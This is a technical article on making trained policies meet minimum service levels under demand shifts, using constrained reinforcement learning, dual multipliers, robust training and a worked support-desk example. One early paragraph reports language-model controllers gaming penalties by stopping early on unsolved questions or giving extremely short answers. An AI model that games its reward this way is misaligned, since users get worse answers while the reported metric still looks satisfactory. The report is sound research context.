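# Keeping minimum service levels when demand changes after deployment

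## What a service floor is and how a policy is trained to meet it

A service floor is a stated minimum for how often a service does its job, such as at least 90% of the requests reaching a support desk ending with a satisfied customer. Operators set floors because most automated services are also meant to cut costs. A system can cut costs by doing the same work more cheaply or by giving people less help than they need, and both appear as the same saving in the accounts.

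Since January 2026, private firms in six states have used AI to assess doctors' requests for approval of certain procedures under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The programme is called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). According to *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a firm can earn a share of the spending that its refusals avert. CMS also lists safeguards: a licensed clinician must review every refusal, a refusal overturned on appeal earns nothing, and slow or inaccurate work lowers the payment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, reports that low quality scores reduce the payment by only 5–10%, and that two firms refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. A cut of that size is a small penalty for poor service and does not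 set a minimum standard. CMS can also expel a firm for poor performance, which comes closer to a minimum. Nobody yet knows how much needed care patients lost. A research letter in the journal JAMA, described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, found that use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six states relative to other states, but could not determine how much of that care was waste.

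Trained systems learn the same shortcut. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies a controller that manages how much a language model reasons before it answers. The paper warns that under a simple penalty for exceeding the reasoning budget, the controller can stop early on questions it has not solved to avoid being penalized. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty proportional to answer length drove a model towards extremely short answers. Neither reward included a minimum for correct answers.

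### The four parts of a floor

To define a service floor fully, an operator must specify the quantity measured, the population covered, the averaging period and the minimum level. Changing any of these changes what the operator promises, and the telephone lines of the IRS, the US tax agency, provide an example of each.

For two decades the IRS's best-known service figure was its "Level of Service", which stood at 73% in the 2026 filing season. *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026), an IRS release about the findings of the agency's independent in-house advocate, reports that employees answered 9.9 million of 48.1 million calls, or 21%. Both figures can be right because Level of Service leaves out calls that go to an automated response, callers who hang up before they reach a queue, and every line outside the Accounts Management group. Some of the worst service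 was on those other lines. Employees answered 31% of calls from people who could not pay their tax in full and wanted to pay in instalments, and 19% of calls on the line for people whose returns the agency had held back on suspicion of identity theft.

The measurement period also matters. Johnson and Holtzblatt note in *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?* that the IRS publishes separate figures for the filing season and the whole year, and that the yearly figure tends to be lower because staff move to other work after 15 April. The agency had planned on a level of 85% for 2026, but it hired only two-thirds of the new staff it said this would take and lowered the target to 70%. A result of 73% would therefore meet the target only because it was lowered. In January 2026 the agency's chief executive announced that it would replace the measure with others, such as the average speed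 of answer. Johnson and Holtzblatt point out that he had not explained how these would count a caller who gets an automated reply.

A floor on one service can draw effort away from another that has none, so the higher target was not simply better. According to the IRS release, high targets in earlier years meant staffing the phones so heavily that employees spent over a million hours a year waiting for calls while paper cases piled up. The advocate herself had recommended a modest reduction.

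Service contracts for language models now use floors of the same kind. *MESS+* (Woisetschläger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing a model for each request as a problem of minimising average cost while a stated share of requests gets a satisfactory response over time. The paper advises aiming slightly above the contracted share, because the achieved average can end slightly below the target.

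### A support desk with a floor of 0.90

The rest of the discussion uses a small invented example. A support desk receives simple and hard requests, can tell them apart on arrival, and sends each one to a cheap handler or a full handler.

| Handler | Cost per request | Simple requests satisfied | Hard requests satisfied | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1 | 95% | 40% | No relevant limit |
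| Full | 5 | 95% | 90% | 500 an hour |

During training, 1,000 requests arrive each hour, 800 simple and 200 hard. The floor is 0.90, which means at least 90% of all requests must be satisfied over the long run.

If the cheap handler takes everything, it satisfies 760 simple requests and 80 hard ones. That is 840 out of 1,000, a service rate of 0.84, and the desk misses the floor. Sending simple requests to the full handler would not help, since both handlers satisfy 95% of them and the full one costs five times as much. The only useful change is to upgrade hard requests. Each upgrade costs 4 more and raises the chance of satisfaction from 40% to 90%, so if x is the share of hard requests that get full handling, then

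service = 0.84 + 0.10x

and the floor requires x to be at least 0.6. The cheapest policy that meets the floor therefore gives full handling to 60% of hard requests, chosen at random, and cheap handling to everything else. It uses 120 of the full handler's 500 places and costs 1,480 an hour, or 1.48 per request. Upgrading every hard request would bring service to 0.94 at a cost of 1.80 per request.

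This result depends on which requests the floor covers. Under the cheapest policy, the desk satisfies 95% of simple requests and only 70% of hard ones, yet exactly 90% overall. A floor of 0.90 on hard requests alone would force the desk to upgrade all of them.

### Turning the floor into a price

With two handlers and two kinds of request, arithmetic is enough. Real systems face many situations whose satisfaction rates nobody knows in advance, so developers train the policy, and they need a form of the problem that training can work on. The usual one is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In it a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each situation, earns a reward at every step while one or more other averages must stay within limits. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that fits a floor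 directly:

maximise V₀(π) subject to V₁(π) ≥ c

Here π is the policy, V₀ is its long-run average reward, V₁ is its long-run average service, and c is the floor. For the support desk, the reward is the negative of the cost, V₁ is the share of requests satisfied, and c is 0.90.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises a single reward and has no place for a side condition. The remedy is to fold the condition into the reward by means of the Lagrangian,

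L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + λ(V₁(π) − c)

in which the Lagrange multiplier λ, never negative, is the price of falling short. At the desk λ is in units of cost per satisfied request. Upgrading a hard request costs 4 and adds half a satisfied request on average, so the upgrade is worth making when 0.5λ exceeds 4, that is, when λ is above 8. Below 8 the best policy upgrades nothing and service is 0.84. Above 8 it upgrades every hard request and service is 0.94. At exactly 8 these two policies tie, along with every mixture of them, and the 60% policy is one of the mixtures.

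A weight chosen by hand is therefore a poor substitute for a floor. *xRouter* (2025) trains a system that sends requests to different language models, using the reward success × (K − λ × cost), where K is a fixed bonus and λ is a weight on cost, not on service. With that reward, the support desk would send hard requests to the full handler whenever K is more than 8.2 times λ, and to the cheap handler otherwise. This rule does not take the 0.90 floor into account. A developer could try different weights until service was above the floor, but would have to try again whenever costs or satisfaction rates changed.

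The dual update replaces the trial and error with a rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − measured service))

λ rises when service over the last period was below the floor and falls when it was above. The step size η sets how far λ moves for a given gap. Suppose the desk starts at λ = 0, measures service once an hour, uses η = 30 and always follows the best policy for the current λ, with no chance variation in service. For five hours it upgrades nothing, service is 0.84, and λ climbs by 1.8 an hour to reach 9.0. In the sixth hour it upgrades every hard request, service is 0.94, and λ drops by 1.2 to 7.8, which switches the upgrades off again. From the sixth hour on, the desk repeats a five-hour cycle with upgrades in three hours and none in two. Average service over the cycle is 0.90 and average cost is 1.48, the same as for the 60% policy. Service is still below 0.90 in two of every five hours, so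 the desk can meet a floor stated over a day or a week while missing the same floor stated per hour.

Some experimental evidence favors adjusting the penalty for exceeding each limit over using fixed weights. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts (the standing instructions given to a language-model agent) that would raise task success while keeping quantities such as tool use and prompt length within set limits. They tested three task domains with two models each. Some variant of their method, which updates one multiplier per limit from the measured excess, satisfied every limit in all six combinations. Each rival method, whether it used a fixed score or ranked prompts by trade-off, did so in at most one. The researchers were testing their own method, and they say that meeting the limits on an evaluation set does not guarantee meeting them on the whole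 population of requests.

### When pricing can work

Replacing the floor with a weighted service term in the objective relies on strict feasibility, also called Slater's condition, which means that some policy must exceed the floor by a positive margin. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) writes the margin as ξ and requires a policy whose service is at least c + ξ, where c is the floor. Given this condition and bounded rewards, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best value obtainable with the right weight equals the best value of the original constrained problem.

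The condition also keeps the multiplier λ finite, and *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that it gives an explicit upper bound. In the support desk example, no policy can score above the constrained optimum of −1.48 when λ is at its optimal value. Upgrading every hard request costs 1.80 and exceeds the floor by 0.04, so it scores −1.80 + 0.04λ. Since this score cannot exceed −1.48, the optimal λ is at most 8. If the floor is raised to 0.95, the desk cannot meet it, because the best service level it can reach is 0.94. Measured service then falls short every hour, and λ grows without limit but service does not improve.

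An excessive penalty can do harm before that point. Liu and colleagues capped λ in their work on answer length because a large enough penalty would make a short wrong answer score better than a long correct one.

### What stays fixed after release

In ordinary training, the dual update stops when training ends. Liu and colleagues describe λ as the "effective price of tokens" (the units of text a model produces), and raise or lower it after each batch according to whether answers ran over budget. They then release the model without λ. Dong and colleagues likewise end their search by returning one prompt. Both the model and the prompt therefore have the trade-off that suited the training data built in.

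Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that, in general, stopping the update at a given step does not guarantee a near-optimal policy. At the support desk, stopping when λ is 9.0 leaves a policy that upgrades every hard request and permanently overspends, while stopping at 7.8 leaves one that upgrades none and permanently misses the floor. Averaging the policies over many cycles gives the 60% mixture, which is right for the training demand, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues caution that such an average is hard to express as a single trained model.

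Suppose the desk releases the 60% policy, which is correct for 800 simple and 200 hard requests an hour. *LACONIC* hints at what can happen when conditions differ from those in training. A model trained to an average budget of 2,000 tokens used 1,556 per answer on one set of mathematics problems and 3,976 on a set of competition questions. The comparison is imperfect because the tests allowed much longer answers than training did, but by then nothing was adjusting the length penalty to correct the overrun. Similarly, a change in the number of requests at the support desk, or in the share of hard ones, can push service below 0.90 even though the policy has not changed.

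An operator has four remedies, and can combine them. It can keep updating λ after deployment, so that a shortfall in one hour makes the policy favor full handling more in the next. It can require a retrained policy to pass a statistical test before it replaces the old one. It can run a monitor that raises an alarm when satisfaction drops by more than chance would explain. Or it can hold a trusted, usually costlier fallback policy in reserve and switch to it when the learned policy is failing or is forecast to fail soon.

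## How a change in load or users breaks a floor that training met

The 60% policy puts the support desk's service level exactly at the 0.90 floor. Training minimized cost subject to that floor, so it left no margin, and any change that makes requests harder to satisfy takes service below it. The policy cannot correct for this because it handles each request separately, sending a hard request to the full handler with probability 0.6 whatever else is happening at the desk.

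Such a change can take three forms. In a mix shift, hard requests become a larger share of the total. In a load shift, the number of requests grows beyond the full handler's capacity. In a changed response, the same handling satisfies fewer people than it did during training. The table shows a calculation for each form with the policy frozen, and another for load and mix changing together.

| Demand | Service under the 60% policy | Best service any policy could reach | Share of hard requests to upgrade for 0.90 |
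|---|---|---|---|
| As in training: 1,000 an hour, 20% hard | 0.90 | 0.94 | 60% |
| 40% hard | 0.85 | 0.93 | 85% |
| 5,000 an hour | 0.89 | 0.89 | Out of reach |
| Full handler satisfies 80% of hard requests, down from 90% | 0.888 | 0.92 | 75% |
| 2,000 an hour and 40% hard | 0.85 | 0.855 | Out of reach |

### A harder mix

Under the released policy, the desk satisfies 95% of simple requests and 70% of hard ones. If hard requests make up a share q of the total, then

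service = 0.95(1 − q) + 0.70q = 0.95 − 0.25q

The floor holds only up to q = 0.20, the share of hard requests in training. Above that, service falls by one point for every four-point increase in q. At q = 0.40 service is 0.85, which is below the floor, even though the frozen policy leaves 260 of the full handler's 500 places empty. Upgrading 85% of hard requests would use 340 places and bring service back to 0.90, but it would raise the cost per request from 1.96 to 2.36.

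When the mix is easier, the desk overspends instead. At q = 0.10 the policy delivers 0.925, and the desk pays 1.24 per request when 1.04 would have met the floor.

A little slack helps with small shifts. If the desk had trained for 0.91, it would upgrade 70% of hard requests and meet the 0.90 floor up to q = 0.25. This slack would cost an extra 0.08 per request every day.

### More requests than the full handler can take

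At 5,000 requests an hour with the usual mix, 1,000 are hard and the policy assigns 600 of them to the full handler, which has room for only 500, or 10% of all requests. If the other 100 go to the cheap handler, service is 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.89. If they are queued and then abandoned, it is 0.882. Both handlers perform as well as before, and the requests are no harder.

For a load of N requests an hour, the number of upgrades the floor requires is

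N(1.1q − 0.1)

as long as q is above about 0.09, below which the cheap handler meets the floor alone. With 20% hard requests the full handler runs out of places at about 4,170 requests an hour. Beyond that no policy can meet the floor, and raising λ cannot create capacity.

Changes in load and mix also compound. The desk could handle 2,000 requests an hour at the usual mix, which would need only 240 places, and it could handle 40% hard requests at the usual load. If both changes happened at once, it would need 680 places.

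### The same handling satisfies fewer people

Suppose a software update makes hard problems more difficult to fix, so the full handler satisfies 80% of hard requests instead of 90%. Service falls to 0.888. The desk can still reach the floor by upgrading 75% of hard requests, but each upgrade adds 0.4 of a satisfied request instead of 0.5, so the price at which upgrading becomes worthwhile rises from 8 to 10. A shift in the mix of requests would leave that price at 8.

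A smaller drop in satisfaction with simple requests would lower service more, because there are so many of them. If satisfaction fell from 95% to 93%, service would be 0.884.

A change in load or mix shows up in the desk's arrivals before any customer has reported back, but a changed response shows up only in the outcomes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes similar distinctions for learned policies in general, sorting shifts by the part of the decision problem that changes. In its grid-world tests, one shift moves the agent's starting position, another makes fixed obstacles move, and a third changes the rewards for the same events. If each request counts as a fresh start, a harder mix at the desk is like the first shift. A full handler is like the second because it changes what follows from an action, and a changed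 response is like the third because it changes the score that the same action earns.

### One overall floor or a floor for each group

Even when the overall figure is 0.90, the desk fails three in ten people with hard requests. The overall floor also protects these people less when there are fewer of them. If q is the share of requests that are hard, the cheapest policy that meets the floor satisfies a share 0.95 − 0.05/q of them, which is 82.5% when 40% of requests are hard, 70% when 20% are, and 45% when 10% are. If the hard share fell to 10% and the desk retrained for the same floor, the service report would still show 0.90 while more than half of the customers with hard requests were dissatisfied.

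The alternative is to set a separate floor for each group, which in a CMDP means one constraint and one multiplier per group. A floor of 0.90 on hard requests forces the desk to upgrade all of them, which raises the cost per request by about a fifth. It also protects the desk almost completely against mix shift, because service becomes 0.95 − 0.05q, which is at least 0.90 for every mix as long as the full handler has room.

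At the usual mix, the full handler reaches capacity at 2,500 requests an hour, so the group floor fails at a much lower load than the overall floor. The group floor also has no margin, because the full handler can succeed on at most 90% of hard requests. Strict feasibility therefore fails, and any decline in the handler's success rate immediately breaks the floor. Floors of 80% for hard requests and 90% overall might be more workable. They would cost 1.64 per request, and both would hold until a third of requests are hard.

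Group floors protect only the groups the operator has named. The "hard requests" group may include requests from people whom the desk serves badly, such as those writing in a second language, and the operator would again not notice if their share of the group grew. Measurements are noisier for smaller groups. With 200 hard requests an hour and true satisfaction of 90%, chance moves the hourly figure by about two points either way. With 20 requests an hour, chance moves it by nearly seven points, so a floor for a small group needs a longer averaging period.

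### Training for the worst case

One remedy needs no adjustment after release. The developer trains the policy to meet the floor in every environment that might plausibly occur, and then leaves it alone. The collection of those environments is the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as the set of all plausible transition probabilities, for instance those consistent with a historical dataset. With U for the set, the problem from training becomes

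maximise the lowest V₀(π) over U, subject to the lowest V₁(π) over U being at least c

Suppose the desk's past records show that between 10% and 40% of requests were hard, and that volume was always 1,000 requests an hour. The worst case for service is 40%, so the robust policy always upgrades 85% of hard requests, which meets the floor throughout that range.

Real problems have too many states for this kind of arithmetic, and the worst environment depends on the policy. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, built an algorithm for that situation called Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO). Their uncertainty set lets the transition probabilities vary independently for each pair of situation and action. Each round of training has two steps:

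1. The algorithm searches the set for the environment in which the current policy earns the least reward, and improves the policy there. The new policy must stay close to the old one, within a distance δ measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
2. It then searches for the environment in which the current policy does worst on the constraint, which may be a different one. If the improved policy would break the constraint there, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest policy that satisfies an approximation of the constraint.

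The second step is there because an improved policy may fall below the floor, and a policy that starts below the floor may have no nearby policy that meets it.

Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the damage that one round can do. If the current policy meets the floor, the worst-case service of the next one is at least

c − ε − K√(δ/2)

where ε is the error in finding the worst environment and K is a constant that depends on the problem. The bound permits a shortfall and says that smaller steps make it smaller. As a number to rely on it is very loose. Sun and colleagues add up service over time with a discount factor γ, which gives later steps less weight. With two actions and γ = 0.9 the total can never exceed 10, yet K is above 4,200. Keeping the permitted shortfall below 1 would take a δ of about one ten-millionth. The companion result on reward has the same form, and limits how far worst-case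 reward can fall in a round without guaranteeing that it rises.

### What the experiments found

The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from its test results. Sun and colleagues compared RCPO with four other methods on three small problems, running each method five times. PCPO and CUP train under the constraint, but only for a single environment. R3C estimates worst-case values but improves the policy in the ordinary way. Robust value iteration trains for the worst case but ignores the constraint.

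| Task | Required total | Radius of the uncertainty set | Methods that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler betting on coin tosses | 2.5 | 0.10 | RCPO only |
| Walk along a chain of 40 nodes | 6 | 0.15 | All five |
| Crossing a 4 × 4 frozen lake with holes | 0.7 | 0.10 | RCPO only |

On the gambler problem, RCPO also earned almost as much as robust value iteration, which had no constraint to meet. R3C failed even though it accounts for the worst case when it scores a policy. Its improvement step does not allow for the worst environment changing as the policy changes.

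A fourth test used neural networks and a simulated robot that gathers green apples while limiting how much red fruit it collects. With random noise added to the environment, RCPO met the limit and earned much more reward than the three non-robust methods. The paper omits CUP's constraint figures because CUP broke the limit so badly.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with a different algorithm. When the policy's worst-case performance violates the constraint, the algorithm updates the policy to reduce the violation. Otherwise it updates the policy to increase reward, and it keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. On a grid where the agent can slip, it learned a longer, safer path, while the non-robust version took the short path beside the hazards.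 In a simulated car task with a speed limit, the robust policy broke the limit much less often than the non-robust one when gravity was 20% stronger.

These are games and simulated control tasks. None has a queue, a handler with limited places or a changing population of users, so they support the method in principle but give no estimate of how well it would protect a service floor.

### Why the price method can fail here

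With a single environment, the right Lagrange multiplier recovers the best policy that meets the floor. Ma and colleagues prove that this can fail when the policy must meet the floor across an uncertainty set, which is why they avoided a multiplier. In their example, one state earns reward and another earns service, and an action moves the agent from the first to the second with a probability known only to lie in a range. Reward is lowest if the move happens often, and service is lowest if it happens rarely. Any weighted sum of the two worst cases is therefore a score that no single environment could give.

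The resulting error can be small. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the discount factor is 0.5, the probability of staying put is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the required service total is 1/9. The best policy earns 1.70, and the price method gives 1.73. Ma and colleagues add that a price-based algorithm may still find the best policy despite such a gap. The problem does not arise at the support desk, because the day with the most hard requests is the worst day for both cost and service.

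Even with the right weight on the constraint, training on the weighted sum can stall at a poor policy because the gradients for the reward and the constraint cancel out. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. They also proposed an alternative, with a proof that it would find a near-optimal policy, but the paper now opens with an erratum withdrawing the near-optimality result.

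*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, a follow-up by Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), explains why. It describes a problem with three states, two actions, two possible environments and no constraint, in which a standard training method stays near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 although another has a cost of 0.1. It also proves that finding a near-optimal policy under robust constraints is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Ma and colleagues also had to correct their own guarantee after reviewers found a mistake. The corrected guarantee allows a gap from the best policy that grows with the size of the uncertainty set.

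Robust training can still be useful, but an operator should not rely on theory alone to conclude that the trained policy meets the floor. If the set is a short list of environments, the operator can check by running the finished policy in each one, which is far easier than finding the best policy.

### The daily cost and the edge of the set

The robust desk policy upgrades 85% of hard requests on ordinary days as well as bad ones. When the usual 20% of requests are hard, it delivers 0.925 and costs 1.68 per request, compared with 1.48 for the policy it replaced. If the share of hard requests rises to 40% on one day a month, the desk pays the extra 0.20 per request on the other 29 days for protection it does not use. A rule based on each day's actual mix would cost 1.48 per request on those 29 days and 2.36 on the bad day, the same as the robust policy.

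Awad, Ahmed and Wang (2026) point out in *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* that covering large shifts means enlarging the set, which makes the resulting policies too pessimistic. The usual way of building the set, which lets each situation and action have its own worst case, can also make policies overly conservative, as Kitamura and colleagues (2026) note. At the desk, such a set could combine the worst month of the cheap handler with the worst month of the full handler, even if the two had never coincided.

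Robust training protects a policy only against the set of changes the developer prepared it for. When half of all requests are hard, the robust desk policy delivers 0.8875. At 5,000 requests an hour it does no better than the old policy, at 0.89, because the developer prepared it only for a change in the mix of requests, and the full handler has no places left. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of 17 robust training algorithms, makes the general point that robustness to one shift need not carry over to other shifts or to combinations of them.

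Choosing the set is therefore the main decision. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes which shifts to treat as plausible during training as the central question. For scale, the KL radius of 0.10 in the experiments above would let the desk's share of hard requests rise from 20% to roughly 40%. The shape of the set also matters. For problems with many states, one of the versions that Sun and colleagues describe builds the worst environment by reweighting outcomes that were already possible in training, so a kind of request that training never included keeps a probability of zero. The survey covers sets based on how far probability has to move between outcomes, which can include new kinds of request that resemble familiar ones.

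Researchers working on robust training have also paid more attention to reward than to floors. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses simulated diabetes care, describes keeping constraints under a shift as largely unexplored. One way to reduce the everyday loss from robust training is to centre a smaller set of conditions on an estimate of the new ones. Awad and colleagues do this by combining a few samples from the new environment with knowledge of how it relates to the old one. In their tests on standard control problems, this outperformed both robust and non-robust alternatives. But the method needs those samples, and a support desk has none until the change has begun.

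## Letting the policy read a multiplier that keeps updating

Robust training requires the developer to predict the worst demand before release. An operator can instead keep the dual update running after deployment, so that the multiplier λ rises whenever measured service is below the floor, whatever caused the shortfall. This helps only if the policy responds to λ. The released 60% policy does not, because training built a single trade-off between cost and service into it.

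Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a single policy network that works for every value of λ. It chooses each action from the state, which describes the current situation, and the current λ, which sets the penalty for falling short. They call the method state-augmented constrained reinforcement learning because it adds λ to the state.

### Training over many prices, then running the update

The dual update does not run at all during training. The developer repeats three steps:

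1. Draw a situation and a value of λ at random, for example with λ spread evenly between 0 and 15.
2. Score each action by r₀ + λ(r₁ − c), where r₀ is the action's reward and r₁ its service score. At the desk, r₀ is minus the cost of handling the request, and r₁ is 1 for a satisfied customer and 0 otherwise.
3. Adjust the policy to raise the long-run average of that score, using any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

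If training succeeds, the network learns a family of policies, and the value of λ it receives selects the one that maximises the Lagrangian for that value. At the desk, the ideal network upgrades hard requests only when λ is above 8.

In use, the operator runs a loop:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Run the policy with the current λ for T₀ steps. At the desk, T₀ is the 1,000 requests that arrive in an hour.
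3. Measure average service over those steps.
4. Apply the dual update to λ and go back to step 2.

The network's weights stay as they were at release. Only λ changes, and there is one λ for each floor.

An operator could also keep training the policy while it is in use, adjusting its weights after each change in λ. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried this on a small test problem and found a long lag. At about the 382,000th rollout (a short run of the policy), λ crossed the value at which the policy should have switched, but the policy did not switch until about the 390,000th because the network had to relearn what to do at the new value of λ. In the meantime, λ kept rising and the shortfall grew. With λ as an input, the policy had nothing to relearn and switched in the same rollout that λ crossed the value. The two runs used very different step sizes, so the counts are not directly comparable.

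### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The method comes with a theorem, which rests on three assumptions:

- Strict feasibility, which the desk has with a margin of 0.04.
- Bounded rewards: the gap between any single service score and the floor is never more than some number B. At the desk B is 0.9, the gap left by a dissatisfied customer.
- Unbiased service estimates: the average measured over T₀ steps equals, in expectation, the long-run service of the policy that was running.

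Suppose these hold and the policy maximises the Lagrangian at every λ it receives. Then, writing P* for the best average reward that any policy meeting the floor can earn,

long-run average service ≥ c, with probability one

long-run expected average reward ≥ P* − ηB²/2

The first line holds because λ equals η times the total shortfall so far, if we ignore the rule that λ cannot go below zero. (Virtual queues use the same running total request by request.) If average service stayed below the floor forever, λ would grow without limit. Strict feasibility rules that out, because a high enough λ makes beating the floor worth more than any saving, so the policy overshoots the floor and λ comes back down. Under the training demand, the desk's λ never exceeds 9.6. With η = 30, the accumulated shortfall therefore never exceeds 0.32 of an hour's requests, or 320 customers, however long the desk runs.

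The second line is much weaker than it looks when the step size is large. With η = 30 and B = 0.9, it permits a loss of 12.15 per request, though sending every request to the full handler costs only 5. But the proof uses B only to limit the gap measured over a whole period, and without chance variation the desk's hourly gap never exceeds 0.06. Replacing B with 0.06 lowers the permitted loss to 0.054. The actual loss is zero, because the desk's five-hour cycle costs 1.48 per request, the same as the best policy.

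The assumption of unbiased estimates is the easiest of the three to break. If an hour of cheap handling leaves a backlog of repeat callers, the next hour's figure partly depends on the previous hour's policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem that allows for this bias. It requires periods long enough to keep the bias small, and an additional condition on how fast the Lagrangian's best value worsens as λ moves away from its optimum. The floor still holds in the long run, but the theorem permits a slightly larger loss of reward.

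Neither version accounts for inaccurate scores. If the desk's satisfaction survey read three points too high, the update would hold the survey figure at 0.90 while the true service level was 0.87.

### A task that no fixed price can produce

Both lines of the theorem describe the trajectory, the sequence of actions and results over time. They do not guarantee that the policy running at any given moment is good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the difference with what they call the monitoring problem.

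An agent moves among three places. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂. From R₁ or R₂ it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R₁ and R₂, and should otherwise spend as much time as possible at R₀. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two available moves at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

The two floors can be replaced with multipliers, λ₁ and λ₂. The agent then receives a reward of 1 for each step at R₀, λ₁ for each step at R₁ and λ₂ for each step at R₂, minus a constant that does not affect its choices.

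- If both prices are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ at every chance and spends half its time there. The other half cannot cover the two thirds that the floors require.
- If either price is above 1, the agent goes to whichever of R₁ and R₂ has the higher price and stays there for ever.
- If both prices are exactly 1, every policy earns the same. The coin toss is among the best policies, but so is everything else, and training has no reason to find it.

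So no fixed weighting produces the required behaviour, even though the correct multipliers are known exactly. This difficulty is common because problems with constraints often need a policy that randomises, whereas those without constraints always have a best policy that doesn't. When randomising is needed, several policies must tie at the correct λ, and the developer can't tell from λ which of them to use.

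Continuing to update the multiplier works around this by switching between policies. In a run of 1,000 rollouts of ten steps each, the agent's probability of staying at R₁ jumped between 0 and 1 as λ₁ crossed 1. The agent didn't spend exactly a third of its time in R₁ in any single rollout, but it did on average over the whole run. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues then trained a policy for a larger version, in which the agent moves about a square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four floors. That version had no competing reward, so the results don't show how much reward an agent would lose by meeting the floors.

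### The support desk before and after a mix shift

The desk behaves the same way. No value of λ makes the trained policy upgrade 60% of hard requests, so the update reaches the floor by controlling how long λ stays above and below 8.

| Share of requests that are hard | Service with λ below 8 | Service with λ above 8 | Share of hours above 8 that gives 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in training | 0.84 | 0.94 | 60% |
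| 40%, after the shift | 0.73 | 0.93 | 85% |

The last column follows from the other two. At 40% hard, service is 0.73 + 0.20p, where p is the share of hours spent above 8, so service equals 0.90 when p is 0.85.

The update reaches this share without anyone measuring the new mix. With η = 30, an hour without upgrades now leaves service 0.17 below the floor and raises λ by 5.1. An hour with upgrades leaves service 0.03 above the floor and lowers λ by 0.9. The desk settles into a 20-hour cycle with upgrades in 17 hours and none in the other three. Average service is 0.90 and average cost is 2.36 per request, the lowest of any policy that meets the floor at that mix. The frozen 60% policy would have kept average service at 0.85.

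Because of the switching, people with the same problem can get very different help depending on when they call, which the average doesn't show. During the three hours without upgrades, the desk satisfies only 40% of people with hard requests, compared with 90% the rest of the time. Measuring service and updating λ more than once an hour would shorten each period without upgrades. A smaller η would not, because it shrinks the rises and falls of λ in the same proportion and leaves the 20-hour cycle unchanged.

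### Minimum data rates for wireless users

The largest body of experiments comes from wireless networks, where each user's minimum data rate is a service floor with its own λ. Pairs of transmitters and receivers share one channel. Each transmitter sets its own power, and raising it improves that transmitter's connection but interferes with nearby ones. The aim is to maximise the total data rate while keeping every user's average rate above the minimum. A policy that maximised only the total would give users with poor connections little or no service.

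In *State-Augmented Learnable Algorithms for Resource Management in Wireless Networks*, NaderiAlizadeh, Eisen and Ribeiro (2022) applied the method with a graph neural network, which processes points and the links between them. Each point is a transmitter–receiver pair and carries that user's λ, while the links carry the strength of the signal or interference between pairs. During training they drew every λ uniformly between 0 and 1, and in use they started every λ at zero and updated it every five steps.

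They compared the state-augmented policy with three alternatives: transmitting at full power everywhere, a scheduling rule called ITLinQ that switches on only transmitters that will not interfere too much, and a graph neural network trained with multipliers but not given them as inputs. On one network of 50 pairs, used for both training and testing, only the state-augmented policy gave all 50 users the minimum rate. Across many test networks, it also did much better for the worst-served users, though its mean rate was slightly lower.

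The transmitters switched much as the support desk does. In the example NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues plot, a transmitter used full power while its user's average rate was below the minimum, then alternated between on and off to keep the rate up without interfering with its neighbours more than necessary. When the researchers stopped updating λ partway through a 500-step run, more users ended below the minimum.

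Their version of the theorem covers several floors at once. The permitted loss of reward grows in proportion to the number of floors, and there is a further loss because the trained network only approximates the ideal policy for each λ.

*Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues, 2025) improved on two weak points of this design. One was the choice of λ in training. Drawing λ uniformly spends training on values that never occur and may miss some that do. With the 2022 step size of 20, if a user's rate fell 0.05 short of the minimum, a single update would raise λ by 1, the full width of the range used in training. Uslu and colleagues begin with a uniform draw, but after every two passes through the training data they pause, run the dual update with the weights frozen, and store the values of λ that it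 produces. They then draw λ from the stored values until the next pause, so that the policy trains on the values it will receive in use.

The other weak point was starting at zero. Users with poor connections need a high λ, and until it has climbed they get too little. At the support desk the same problem causes the first five hours at 0.84. Uslu and colleagues prove that, after K updates from a starting value λ₀, the average λ is close to optimal in the sense that the best value of the Lagrangian there exceeds its minimum by at most

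ηS²/2 + (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηK)

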